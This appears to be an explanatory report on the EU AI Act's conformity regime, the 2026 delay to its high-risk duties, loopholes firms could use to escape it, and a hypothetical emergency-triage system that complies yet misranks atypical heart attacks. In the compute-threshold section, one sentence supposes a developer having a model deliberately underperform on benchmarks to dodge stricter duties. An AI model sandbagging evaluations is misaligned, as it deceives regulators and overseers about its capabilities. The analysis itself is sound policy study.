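# Stress-testing AI regulations with systems that comply but remain unsafe

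## Compliance, safety and how a conformity regime works

A conformity regime is a set of rules under which a product may go on sale only after someone has checked it against written requirements. Lifts, toys, pacemakers and radios have gone through such checks in Europe for decades, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act extends the method to artificial intelligence. The check establishes whether a system meets the requirements, which is a separate matter from whether it is safe. This leaves open whether an AI system can satisfy the whole regime and still be dangerous, and whether a regulator could find that out by trying it.

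Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, applied for an energy-efficiency label for an imaginary petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. They got the label. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), officials agreed that probably nobody had read the product description.

### The EU AI Act in outline

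The Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build face databases. Most AI falls into the lowest level and carries no special duties. The next level up includes systems such as chatbots and image generators, whose makers must let people know that they are dealing with a machine or synthetic content.

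High-risk systems fall in between and carry heavy duties. Some, such as the software in a surgical robot, are parts of products already covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Others are standalone systems used in the eight areas that Annex III names as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

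Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Lighter duties fall on deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as a bank that screens loan applicants with software it bought.

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the large models such as OpenAI's GPTs or Google's Gemini on which other firms build products. It treats the model separately from the system that a customer uses. Model providers must give documentation to regulators and to the firms that build on their models. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks. No one certifies a model before its release, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers.

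### The steps, and who pays for them

A company that wants to sell CV-sorting software to European employers once the high-risk rules have begun to apply first asks whether the Act covers its product. The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, for instance, but it covers CV-sorting software. Annex III lists recruitment, so the software is high-risk unless an exception applies. The company makes this classification itself, at its own expense. The classification depends heavily on the software's "intended purpose", which the amended statute, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines as the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A national authority can dispute the classification later, but no official approves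 it beforehand.

The EU's legislators set the requirements in the statute. The company must run a risk-management process, manage the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give deployers usable instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the statute does not define numerically.

Standards are meant to supply the missing detail. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, requested by the Commission and cited in the EU's Official Journal, that spells out how to meet a law's requirements. Committees at two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the ones for AI. Companies and other interested bodies send experts and largely pay for their time, so firms that will have to meet a standard help to write it. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but it gives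 the provider a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Many well-known standards do not give this presumption. One is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, though firms can pay for an audit against it.

Someone then has to decide whether the software meets the requirements, a step called the conformity assessment. Under internal control, the provider does this alone. It checks its own quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the software as the documents describe. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, a private or public organisation that an EU state has designated for this work. The notified body examines the quality-management system and the documentation,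 and can call for more tests. The provider usually chooses the notified body, and pays it.

The provider of the CV software must assess it through internal control, with no notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of the official text, sets this procedure for systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover seven of the eight areas, including education, credit and policing. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may also use internal control, but it must go to a notified body if those standards don't exist or it has applied only part of them. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available. AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure in the existing product law, which sometimes requires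 a notified body and sometimes lets a manufacturer that has applied all the relevant harmonised standards do without one.

If the system passes the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility, and puts the CE mark on the product, so the mark is the provider's own statement. If a notified body took part, it also issues a certificate, and its identification number appears next to the CE mark. The certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for systems inside regulated products. The CV company must also register its software in an EU database. A substantial change to the software requires a new assessment, but if the software keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned for and documented at the start don't count as substantial.

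After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents. Market surveillance authorities, which are publicly funded national regulators, can demand documents, investigate, and order a provider to fix or recall a system. The AI Office does this for some systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. For software that went through internal control, an investigation may be the first time anyone outside the company examines it, and it happens only if something brings the software to an authority's attention.

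### Three outcomes

A dangerous system can reach the market through this process in more than one way, and people don't always mean the same thing when they say that such a system "complied".

A *lawful gap* occurs when a system meets every applicable requirement but is still unsafe. For example, a hospital triage tool might have sound documentation, good test results and a doctor overseeing it, yet keep giving patients with one rare infection too low a priority.

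In a *missed breach*, a system breaks a requirement but still passes the assessment. For example, a provider reports an accuracy figure it never measured, and the assessor accepts the figure.

An unsafe system is *out of scope* if the rules, or the strict requirements in them, don't apply to it. One example is an unreliable military targeting system with no civilian use.

An unsafe system can comply in the case of a lawful gap, and the legislators expected this. The European Commission's *Article 82* reproduces a provision headed "Compliant AI systems which present a risk". Under it, a national authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or some other public interest. The authority must then require the operator to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified. EU law on radio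 equipment contains a nearly identical clause, so this kind of provision is not specific to AI. Product lawyers have long assumed that a product can meet written requirements and still be unsafe.

The Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, so a strict lawyer could argue that any system dangerous enough to worry about has not complied, and that lawful gaps therefore don't exist. But Article 82 would serve no purpose if every unsafe system were already in breach. The lawyer's argument still has some force in practice. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but gives no figure at which a risk becomes too high. Because it uses words like "acceptable" and "appropriate", two competent assessors can look at the same failure and disagree about whether the rules allowed it or the provider broke them.

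In a missed breach, the system passes assessment without complying. Stricter requirements would do little to help, since nobody caught the violation of the existing ones. The label on the petrol clock is an example, because GAO had made up the efficiency figures. A real petrol clock that used as little electricity as the form stated would have been closer to a lawful gap. Systems outside the law's scope have nothing to comply with, so only a change to that scope would affect them, not better standards or more careful assessors.

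All this complicates any test. A regulator that submits a dangerous system and sees it approved learns that something is wrong, but perhaps not what. To tell a badly written rule from a careless assessor, it needs to know beforehand which requirement the system breaks, if any.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk part of the Act is not yet running. Duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date an amending law came into force and postponed them: the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament had approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to a press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The main dates are now these:

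| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
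| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists 2 August 2028 as the end of the roll-out. The delay is sixteen months for Annex III systems and a year for systems in regulated products.

Late standards were a large part of the reason, as was governments' slowness in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality-management systems for AI providers, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any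 standards for general-purpose models. It instead points providers to a code of practice, which they can use to show compliance but which brings no presumption of conformity.

As of December 2026, no provider has had to take a system through the Act's high-risk assessment, and there is no body of certificates to examine. An unsafe hiring tool on sale today may well break other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, but it doesn't break the Act's high-risk requirements, because none of them applies yet. Anyone studying how those assessments might fail has to work from the text of the Act or the record of other regimes.

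### Red-teaming a law

Red-teaming means attacking your own side's defences to find weak points before an opponent does. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy. The practice spread to computer security, and companies now routinely pay testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. In *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), the American security technologist Bruce Schneier applies the same thinking to law. He compares the tax code to software because both are sets of rules that turn inputs into outputs, and both contain mistakes their writers didn't foresee. Tax loopholes are like software vulnerabilities, and the accountants and tax lawyers who look for them are like hackers. The comparison has limits. A software company can often issue a fix within days, whereas the Digital Omnibus, which legislators treated as urgent, took nearly eight months from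 proposal to adoption. A hacker also finds out at once whether an attack works, while a clever reading of a statute stays uncertain until a regulator or court rules on it. And the comparison fits lawful gaps and scope problems, which are flaws in the rules, better than it fits missed breaches. Looking for missed breaches is more like an older kind of security test, in which someone presents a forged pass at the gate to see whether the guard checks it.

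## Ways to fall outside the EU AI Act or into a lighter category

In *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, of Brown University and the University of Cambridge, searched the text of the EU AI Act for ways to practise "avoision", legal scholars' word for conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Each strategy they listed had to comply with the letter of the Act, run against its intent in some way, and make economic sense for the firm, usually by costing less than compliance.

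Falling outside the Act or into a lighter category could save a company considerable money. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and may raise development costs by up to 17%. Openly ignoring the law could cost far more, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

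The strategies fall into three tiers, according to how much of the Act still applies to the firm afterwards. In the scope tier, none of the Act applies, because the firm can say that it has no AI system on the EU market. In the exemptions tier, the firm has an AI system on the EU market, but an exemption covers it. In the categories tier, the Act applies, but the firm falls into a category with lighter duties.

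Nearly all of these routes leave an unsafe system outside the whole Act or its strict part, rather than producing a lawful gap. Some entries on the list have little to do with danger. Because the Act also aims at fair competition, Yew and colleagues include a large firm that uses the research exemption to hoard scientists and patents, which would hurt its rivals but not necessarily anyone's safety.

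### Leaving the Act's scope

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, excludes programs that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons".

A hospital might use software that recommends which patients to admit and have a nurse confirm each recommendation. The vendor could argue that the system falls outside the Act because it relies partly on a human and does nothing without one, so it is neither fully machine-based nor autonomous. Yew and colleagues call the human in such a design a "veneer". The nurse's role may not make patients any safer, because people tend to over-rely on a machine's advice and pass its errors on. Article 14 of the Act requires oversight tools to counter this tendency, but a vendor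 outside the Act wouldn't have to supply them.

The vendor's argument looks weak, though, because the definition of an AI system, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, lists "recommendations" alongside "decisions" as outputs. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition also count against the argument, since they treat a system that generates an output by itself as autonomous enough, even if a person has to type in the input. Guidelines don't bind the courts, but a firm would need a judge to disagree with both the guidelines and the plain wording of the definition.

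A firm could also wrap the AI in ordinary software, which Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing". A model prepares the data, a program with human-written rules takes the last step, and the firm presents the whole thing as a rule-based system. The word "solely" in recital 12 is an obstacle, because a human didn't write the rules that the model learned. The case is harder when the firm finishes using the AI before the customer arrives. Suppose a firm uses a model to score every adult in a country for creditworthiness and sells banks the resulting table. The firm has put an AI system into service for its own use, so a provider's duties would plausibly fall on it. Each bank, however, could say that it uses a table rather than an AI system and has none of a deployer's duties, even though mistakes in the table would still lead banks to deny people loans.

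Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to firms outside the EU if someone uses their AI system's output in the EU. A firm may also try to avoid the Act by having a person turn that output into a decision before it reaches the EU. For example, a bank in Lyon might send its loan files to a contractor outside the EU. The contractor's AI scores each applicant, an analyst there looks at the score, and the bank receives only the analyst's yes or no. The contractor can then argue that the bank uses a human decision, not the AI's output, even if the analyst follows the score every time.

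The legislators anticipated part of this. Recital 22 of the Act describes an EU company that contracts work out to an AI user abroad, and extends the Act to output "intended to be used in the Union" in order to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". This covers the simple case, in which the score itself is sent back to Lyon. Yew and colleagues are aware of the recital but think the analyst's involvement still leaves room for dispute. They have a point, since a recital guides how courts read an article but can't add a duty that the article lacks. A court would probably want to know how often the analyst had overruled the AI system.

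Moving the servers achieves less. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established.

### The research and open-source exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if a developer made them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption doesn't require the research to be academic or the results to be public, so a company can claim that its commercial R&D qualifies. Yew and colleagues point out that research datasets already end up in commercial products, sometimes by accident and sometimes through deliberate "data laundering". A firm could move risky work into its research arm and ignore where the results are used.

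The research exemption is meant to end when a system reaches the market. Recital 25, in AGORA's archived full text of the *EU AI Act* (2024), says the Act still applies to a system marketed as a result of research. If that system is high-risk, Article 10 also requires the provider to examine how its training data was collected and where it came from, which should expose a laundered dataset. The Act doesn't require this check when such a dataset ends up in a lower-risk product.

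The Act is less clear about live experiments. Article 2(8) exempts development work before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The research exemption in Article 2(6) has no such exception for real-world testing. Yew and colleagues cite critics who fear that a firm could use a high-risk or even a prohibited system on the public and call it an experiment. The authority's best response is that research was not the system's "sole purpose", if it can show a commercial motive. Academics have the opposite worry. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a 2026 position paper, argues that merely publishing their work may void the exemption.

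The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) covers AI systems "released under free and open-source licences" unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or are subject to transparency duties. So a firm can't make a high-risk hiring tool exempt by publishing its code.

Article 53(2) gives general-purpose models a separate, partial exemption. A provider that publishes the model's parameters, along with information on its architecture and use, is exempt from some documentation duties, though it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk don't qualify. A firm could exploit the exemption through "open-washing", claiming it while sharing little. It might restrict access through sign-up forms, withhold documentation, or publish a model without the safety classifiers that filter its output. A licence that forbids modification conflicts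 with the article's conditions, but those conditions don't require the firm to release the filters. A small company that builds on such a model may lack both the filters and the documentation it needs to find out what the model does without them.

### Article 6(3): the provider as judge

Adding a human reviewer probably doesn't take a system out of the Act, but it may take the system out of the high-risk category. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system in one of the eight Annex III areas as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task; improve the result of work a human has already completed; detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or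 do preparatory work for an assessment. Recital 53 gives modest examples, such as spotting duplicate applications or polishing the language of a finished document.

An important exception is that a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal traits such as their performance at work, always counts as high-risk. The CV-sorting software from the earlier example would almost certainly count as profiling if it ranks candidates. But a program that only copies details from CVs into a standard table for a recruiter to read is arguably doing a procedural or preparatory task. If it regularly drops foreign qualifications, recruiters will reject good candidates without knowing that the qualifications are missing.

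Before selling this program, the provider only has to document its reasons and register the program in the EU database. It has to show the document to a national authority only if asked.

Sandra Wachter, who studies law and technology at Oxford, criticised this arrangement in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in 2024. Earlier drafts of the Act made every system in the listed areas high-risk by default. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, pushed for the derogation despite objections from Parliament's legal office. Wachter calls the exemptions "very vague and far reaching". She is more troubled that a provider needn't wait for anyone to confirm its judgement, which she describes as unusual for the EU. The public can see that a system is registered, but not the assessment behind it. Authorities can demand the assessments but may lack the time and money to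 check many of them. She would have preferred a rule that fixed the level of risk by intended use alone.

The 2026 amendment reduced what the public register shows about these systems. The original proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have ended their registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it. The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, each entry no longer includes the short summary of the provider's grounds for its decision or the list of countries where the system is on sale. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, so an applicant who looks up the CV program would learn that its maker considers it preparatory, but would not learn the reasons for that judgment.

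Authorities can overrule a provider's classification. Under *Article 80*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has "sufficient reason" to think that the provider wrongly classified it as not high-risk. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must make the provider comply. A provider that misclassified its system to escape the requirements also faces a fine. This makes misclassification harder to get away with for systems that attract attention. But the authority usually acts after the sale, and the database, an obvious place to look for suspicious cases, now contains less information. Article 80 has formally applied since August 2026, well before the postponed high-risk classification rules that it is meant to enforce.

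Better guidance would make a provider's bad arguments easier to reject. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6, with a comprehensive list of examples, by 2 February 2026. They were still a draft when the amendment appeared in July, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Deleting any of the four conditions would go further, and the Commission must do so if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that it is necessary to maintain protection. But someone would have to gather that evidence from systems that mostly go unexamined by outsiders.

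### Narrow purposes and passed-on duties

A provider can also try to avoid the high-risk category through the "intended purpose" it states. Software that marks exams is high-risk because Annex III lists education. A general assistant that teachers use for marking may not be, as long as its provider never presents it as a marking tool. In Yew and colleagues' case study on education, a firm could market its product as a general-purpose model with teaching as one of many uses. It would then face at most the duties for a model with systemic risk, which they consider lighter, even though the effect on pupils could be the same.

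This tactic has limits because sales material counts towards the intended purpose. A maker that advertises its assistant to schools as an exam marker has stated an educational purpose, whatever the manual says. It is harder to catch a maker that doesn't advertise this use and waits for schools to discover it.

If a school then adopts the assistant for marking, Article 25(1)(c) treats the school as the new provider, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. Someone therefore always has the provider's duties, but the school didn't build the assistant and may be unable to test it, and the company that built it is no longer the provider of that system. Yew and colleagues therefore expect firms to be "unimaginative" about possible uses. They see a parallel in data protection law, where Microsoft deflected students' requests for information by arguing that their school controlled the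 data.

The 2026 amendment partly addresses the problem. The original provider must now give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing. Breaching these duties can lead to fines. However, the European Union kept an opt-out. The duties don't apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to exempt the company that knows most about how the system fails.

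A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so it has a reason to avoid that label. Yew and colleagues suggest that it might adapt a model by changing the prompts instead of training it further, then argue that it hasn't really modified anything. But the Act's definition is broader than they imply. It covers any change, whatever the technique, that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A new prompt that ruins a credit model's accuracy would count. This would be hard to prove if the bank never tested the model after changing the prompt, because an authority would find no accuracy figures.

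The amendment gave the provider's description more weight for AI inside regulated products. A part now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and software used solely for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes is not a safety component. But under the new Article 6(1b), a lift control module whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if the manufacturer describes it as an energy saver.

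### The compute threshold

General-purpose models fall into a stricter class when they pose "systemic risk". Article 51(2) presumes that a model has the capabilities for this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, though the extra training doesn't suddenly make the model dangerous.

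Yew and colleagues describe several ways to stay below the compute threshold. Smaller models increasingly match larger ones, so a firm may lose little by training one. It can use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one that is over the threshold. Or it can spread training across many devices, which makes the total computation hard to measure and gives the firm an excuse for not knowing it. The Act partly addresses distillation. Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which would include running the large model to produce examples for the small one, but it doesn't clearly count the computation used to train the large model.

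The threshold creates only a presumption. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include test results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, which European Commission (2025), a set of answers to common questions about the Act, lists as open to revision. Keeping a highly capable model's operation count low therefore doesn't legally guarantee that it escapes the stricter duties. But the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission on the basis of that count, as it would above the threshold, so the Commission may have to find the model before designating it.

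Article 51 refers to "indicators and benchmarks" for assessing a model's capabilities without naming them, so a developer could report only those on which its model looks unremarkable. It might also have the model deliberately underperform, though this comes close to deceiving the regulator and may not comply with the letter of the law.

### Untested arguments and proposed fixes

Yew and colleagues present these strategies as hypotheses. No court had interpreted the Act when they wrote, and they accept that rulings may make some of the strategies implausible. Much of their evidence is historical, such as a car that its maker designed to count as a light truck, and whale hunts under a research exemption. They have less evidence from AI firms: companies already offer "general-purpose" AI for education, and Workday, which sells recruitment software, has promoted rules that cover only AI that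 is a "controlling" factor in a decision. Neither example shows a firm redesigning a product to escape the Act.

Yew and colleagues' method can establish that an argument is available, but not how often firms will use it or whether it will succeed. The wording of Article 3(1) counts against a vendor that relies on a human veneer, whereas one that relies on Article 6(3) is using a procedure that legislators wrote for vendors to use. Yew and colleagues also leave out lobbying and work on standards committees, through which a firm can get the rule changed. They add that loopholes may be inherent in written law, and that some lead to useful innovation.

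For the scope tier, they want EU lawmakers to clarify that an AI system stays within the Act when a firm surrounds it with human reviewers or ordinary software, including abroad. They mention other scholars' more drastic proposal to turn the law into an "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act" that also covers rule-based programs, but think it may lack public support. For the exemptions, they would use technical standards to specify what a firm must release before its AI counts as open source. Standards could also define how to count operations when training is spread over many devices, and which benchmarks are meaningful measures of a model.

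Standards would help with counting and testing, but they are unlikely to fix the exemptions, because a harmonised standard can't impose a requirement on a firm that the statute exempts. The proposal most relevant to Article 6(3) is to have independent third parties carry out risk assessments. That would require changing the statute, and the 2026 amendment left the decision with the provider.

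## A hazardous system taken through the Act's high-risk requirements

A provider whose system stays in the high-risk category must meet Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and run the quality-management system that Article 17 requires. No company has had to do this yet, so this example and its figures are hypothetical.

A hypothetical system ranks emergency calls by urgency so that dispatchers know where to send an ambulance first. It handles 100,000 calls a year and ranks 97% of them correctly. About 2,000 of the calls concern heart attacks without the usual chest pain, in which the caller mentions other symptoms, such as nausea or exhaustion. The system ranks only 55% of these calls correctly and gives the other 900 or so too low a priority.

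The software's overall accuracy barely reflects its mistakes on atypical cardiac calls. These calls make up 2% of the total but account for 900 of the 3,000 mistakes a year, or 30%. The other 2,100 mistakes occur in the remaining 98,000 calls, so accuracy on those is about 97.9%. Including the atypical cardiac calls lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 97%.

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers software that sets priorities for emergency services. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, since the ranking plainly influences who gets help first. The provider assesses the system through internal control, but would follow a different procedure if the software also counted as a medical device. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), rewrote Article 43(3) so that a system under both Annex III and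 a product law in Section A of Annex I follows the product law's procedure. The example assumes that no such law applies. The Omnibus also made small changes to Articles 10, 11 and 17 but did not change Article 9 or Articles 12 to 15.

### A provider that never looked

Suppose the provider tests the software on 10,000 past calls, using hospital diagnoses to judge how urgent each one was, and finds about 300 mistakes. Roughly 90 of them are atypical cardiac calls, but nobody notices because the mistakes aren't sorted by diagnosis.

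Article 9 matters most. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and reduce them until the remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". Under internal control, the provider makes that judgement. It files a risk register that lists hazards such as background noise, poor translation and server failure, together with its countermeasures and a test report. Article 9(8) requires "prior defined metrics", so before testing the provider set a target of 95% overall accuracy, which the software exceeded. Atypical heart attacks aren't in the register, so nobody has judged whether that risk is acceptable. The provider can say that it asked experienced dispatchers to list the hazards and worked through their list. But doctors have long known that some heart attacks cause no chest pain,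 and an authority that asked a cardiologist could well decide that the risk was foreseeable. The provider arguably complies, though this is the weakest point in its case.

Article 10 requires data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. The provider files a description of where its calls came from, how it labelled them and how it looked for bias. Its data have the same mix of calls as a real emergency line, so only 2% are atypical cardiac calls and the software had few examples to learn from. If the provider trained and tested the software on calls from the region where customers will use it, Article 42 presumes that it has taken local conditions into account. The provider must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect people's health. A thorough search would probably have revealed the problem, but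 the article doesn't specify how finely a provider must divide its data, so the provider again arguably complies.

The technical documentation under Article 11 must "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies". Annex IV lists its contents, including signed test reports, foreseeable sources of risk, and accuracy both overall and for "specific persons or groups of persons". The provider reports 97% overall and adds separate figures for men and women. Suppose women are half of all patients but two-thirds of those with atypical heart attacks. Accuracy would then be about 96.7% for women and 97.3% for men, and few assessors would worry about that gap. People with atypical heart attacks can't be identified as a group before diagnosis, so the provider can argue that it owed no separate figure for them. Because the documentation must include foreseeable risks, whether the provider complies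 depends on Article 9.

Article 12 is easy to meet. The system must allow the "automatic recording of events". To show compliance, the provider files a specification stating that the software logs the time of each call, its rank and any change a dispatcher makes. But the logs don't have to include the patient's eventual diagnosis, so they can place a call fortieth in the queue without any record that the caller was having a heart attack.

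Article 13 requires the instructions for use to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and to state the system's accuracy and any "known or foreseeable circumstance" that may endanger health. The provider includes the 97% figure, which is correct. Whether the instructions are complete depends on the same question as compliance with Article 9, so the provider arguably complies.

For Article 14, the provider has to show that people can "effectively" oversee the system. It files screenshots, a procedure for overriding the ranking, a stop button and training slides that warn dispatchers not to rely too heavily on the software. Any dispatcher can move a call up the list, but to catch an atypical heart attack, they would have to examine calls near the bottom while apparently more urgent ones waited. The provider arguably still complies, because the system has the oversight features and the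 article doesn't explicitly require the provider to measure how often dispatchers catch the software's mistakes.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. The provider files its test report and a short defence of its metric. Plain accuracy is a poor metric here because it treats ranking a sprained ankle too high as equal to ranking a heart attack too low. Comparing the software with human dispatchers might not settle whether its accuracy is appropriate. If dispatchers without the software ranked 96% of all calls and 80% of atypical cardiac calls correctly, the software would prevent 1,000 mistakes a year overall while adding 500 misranked heart attacks, and assessors would disagree about whether that was appropriate. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a rival product that handled these calls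 well would strengthen an authority's objection, but without such a product the provider arguably complies.

Finally, Article 17 requires a quality-management system with written policies on thirteen subjects, from design control to incident reporting. CEN and CENELEC wrote a standard for this article, known in draft as prEN 18286. The provider files its manual and complies, but it can follow its procedures carefully and still omit the test that would reveal the hazard.

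The software would be a lawful gap if an authority accepted all these arguments, but the same software and documentation would be a missed breach if the authority decided that a competent provider would have foreseen atypical heart attacks. The second view seems stronger because doctors know this hazard well. A clearer example of a lawful gap would be a failure that no textbook predicts, such as low rankings for people who call from one brand of phone.

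### A provider that knew

In a variant of this case, the software is the same, but the provider's engineer did sort the mistakes by diagnosis and found the 55%. The managers decided that a fix would delay the launch, so they left the analysis out of the file and changed nothing.

The Act allows some risk to remain, so a provider doesn't break the law merely by knowing about one. But Article 9(5) requires the provider to remove or reduce the risk through design "in as far as technically feasible", control what it can't eliminate, and give customers the information they need. The company could have collected more examples, sent calls that mention certain symptoms straight to a nurse, or at least put a warning in the manual, but it did none of these. Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This risk falls within that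 limit because a warning would have been easy to add, so the company broke the law.

| Article | Provider that never looked | Provider that knew |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Arguably complies | Breaches: did nothing about a known risk |
| 10, data | Arguably complies | Arguably complies, unless it had traced the mistakes to a gap in the data |
| 11, documentation | Arguably complies | Breaches: left out a test report and a known risk |
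| 12, logs | Complies | Complies |
| 13, instructions | Arguably complies | Breaches: withheld a known limitation |
| 14, human oversight | Arguably complies | Breaches: kept dispatchers from understanding a known limitation |
| 15, accuracy | Arguably complies | Arguably complies: the accuracy is the same |
| 17, quality management | Complies | Breaches: managers bypassed the risk procedure |

Despite five breaches, the knowing provider could file almost the same papers as the unaware one. Its risk register lists the same hazards and its manual gives the same accurate figure of 97%. The companies differ in one analysis, which the knowing provider ran and left out of its file. Annex IV requires "all test reports", so the omission is a breach, but an assessor can't tell that a report is missing without knowing it exists. Proof that the provider knew would come from emails, old versions of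 the code, or an employee willing to talk. An assessor who reran the test and sorted the mistakes by diagnosis would discover the hazard in both cases, but wouldn't learn which company had known about it.

### Who would check the file

Nobody outside the company has to read any of this before the sale. The internal control procedure in Annex VI doesn't require a new test either, so the provider can certify the software based on the 97% it measured during development. It must then keep the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. Customers receive the instructions for use. A distributor has to check that the CE mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions are there, but doesn't have to test the software.

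A market surveillance authority can see far more on request. Article 74 gives it full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data it needs for its work. It can also get the source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. With the test data and the diagnoses, an analyst could find the problem in an afternoon. A provider that gave the authority misleading information would risk a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the consolidated law.

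Annex VII, the route through a notified body, would improve the odds of catching the problem before the sale. The notified body can get full access to the data sets where relevant, can demand more evidence, and must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It also audits the company periodically afterwards. It can examine the trained model itself only after exhausting all other reasonable means. But an assessor who found 97% satisfactory would have no reason to test further. Annex VII doesn't require assessors to break down the results by diagnosis, so catching the problem depends largely on whether the notified body sends someone who knows emergency medicine.

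The provider would assess the emergency software itself, under internal control, with or without a harmonised standard. Following a harmonised standard on accuracy would still help the provider in a later dispute, because under Article 40 the software would be presumed to meet whatever part of Article 15 the standard covered.

Whether that is good for patients depends on what the standard requires. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says they should instead set general requirements which ensure that the metrics and thresholds a provider picks are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". It also calls for documented evidence that providers have identified all relevant foreseeable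 risks, and for tests of human oversight that involve people where necessary. A standard that required providers to report accuracy for each life-threatening condition would have revealed the 55% figure. If the standard only required them to choose, justify and document a metric, the provider could meet it with the 97% figure and gain a presumption of conformity.

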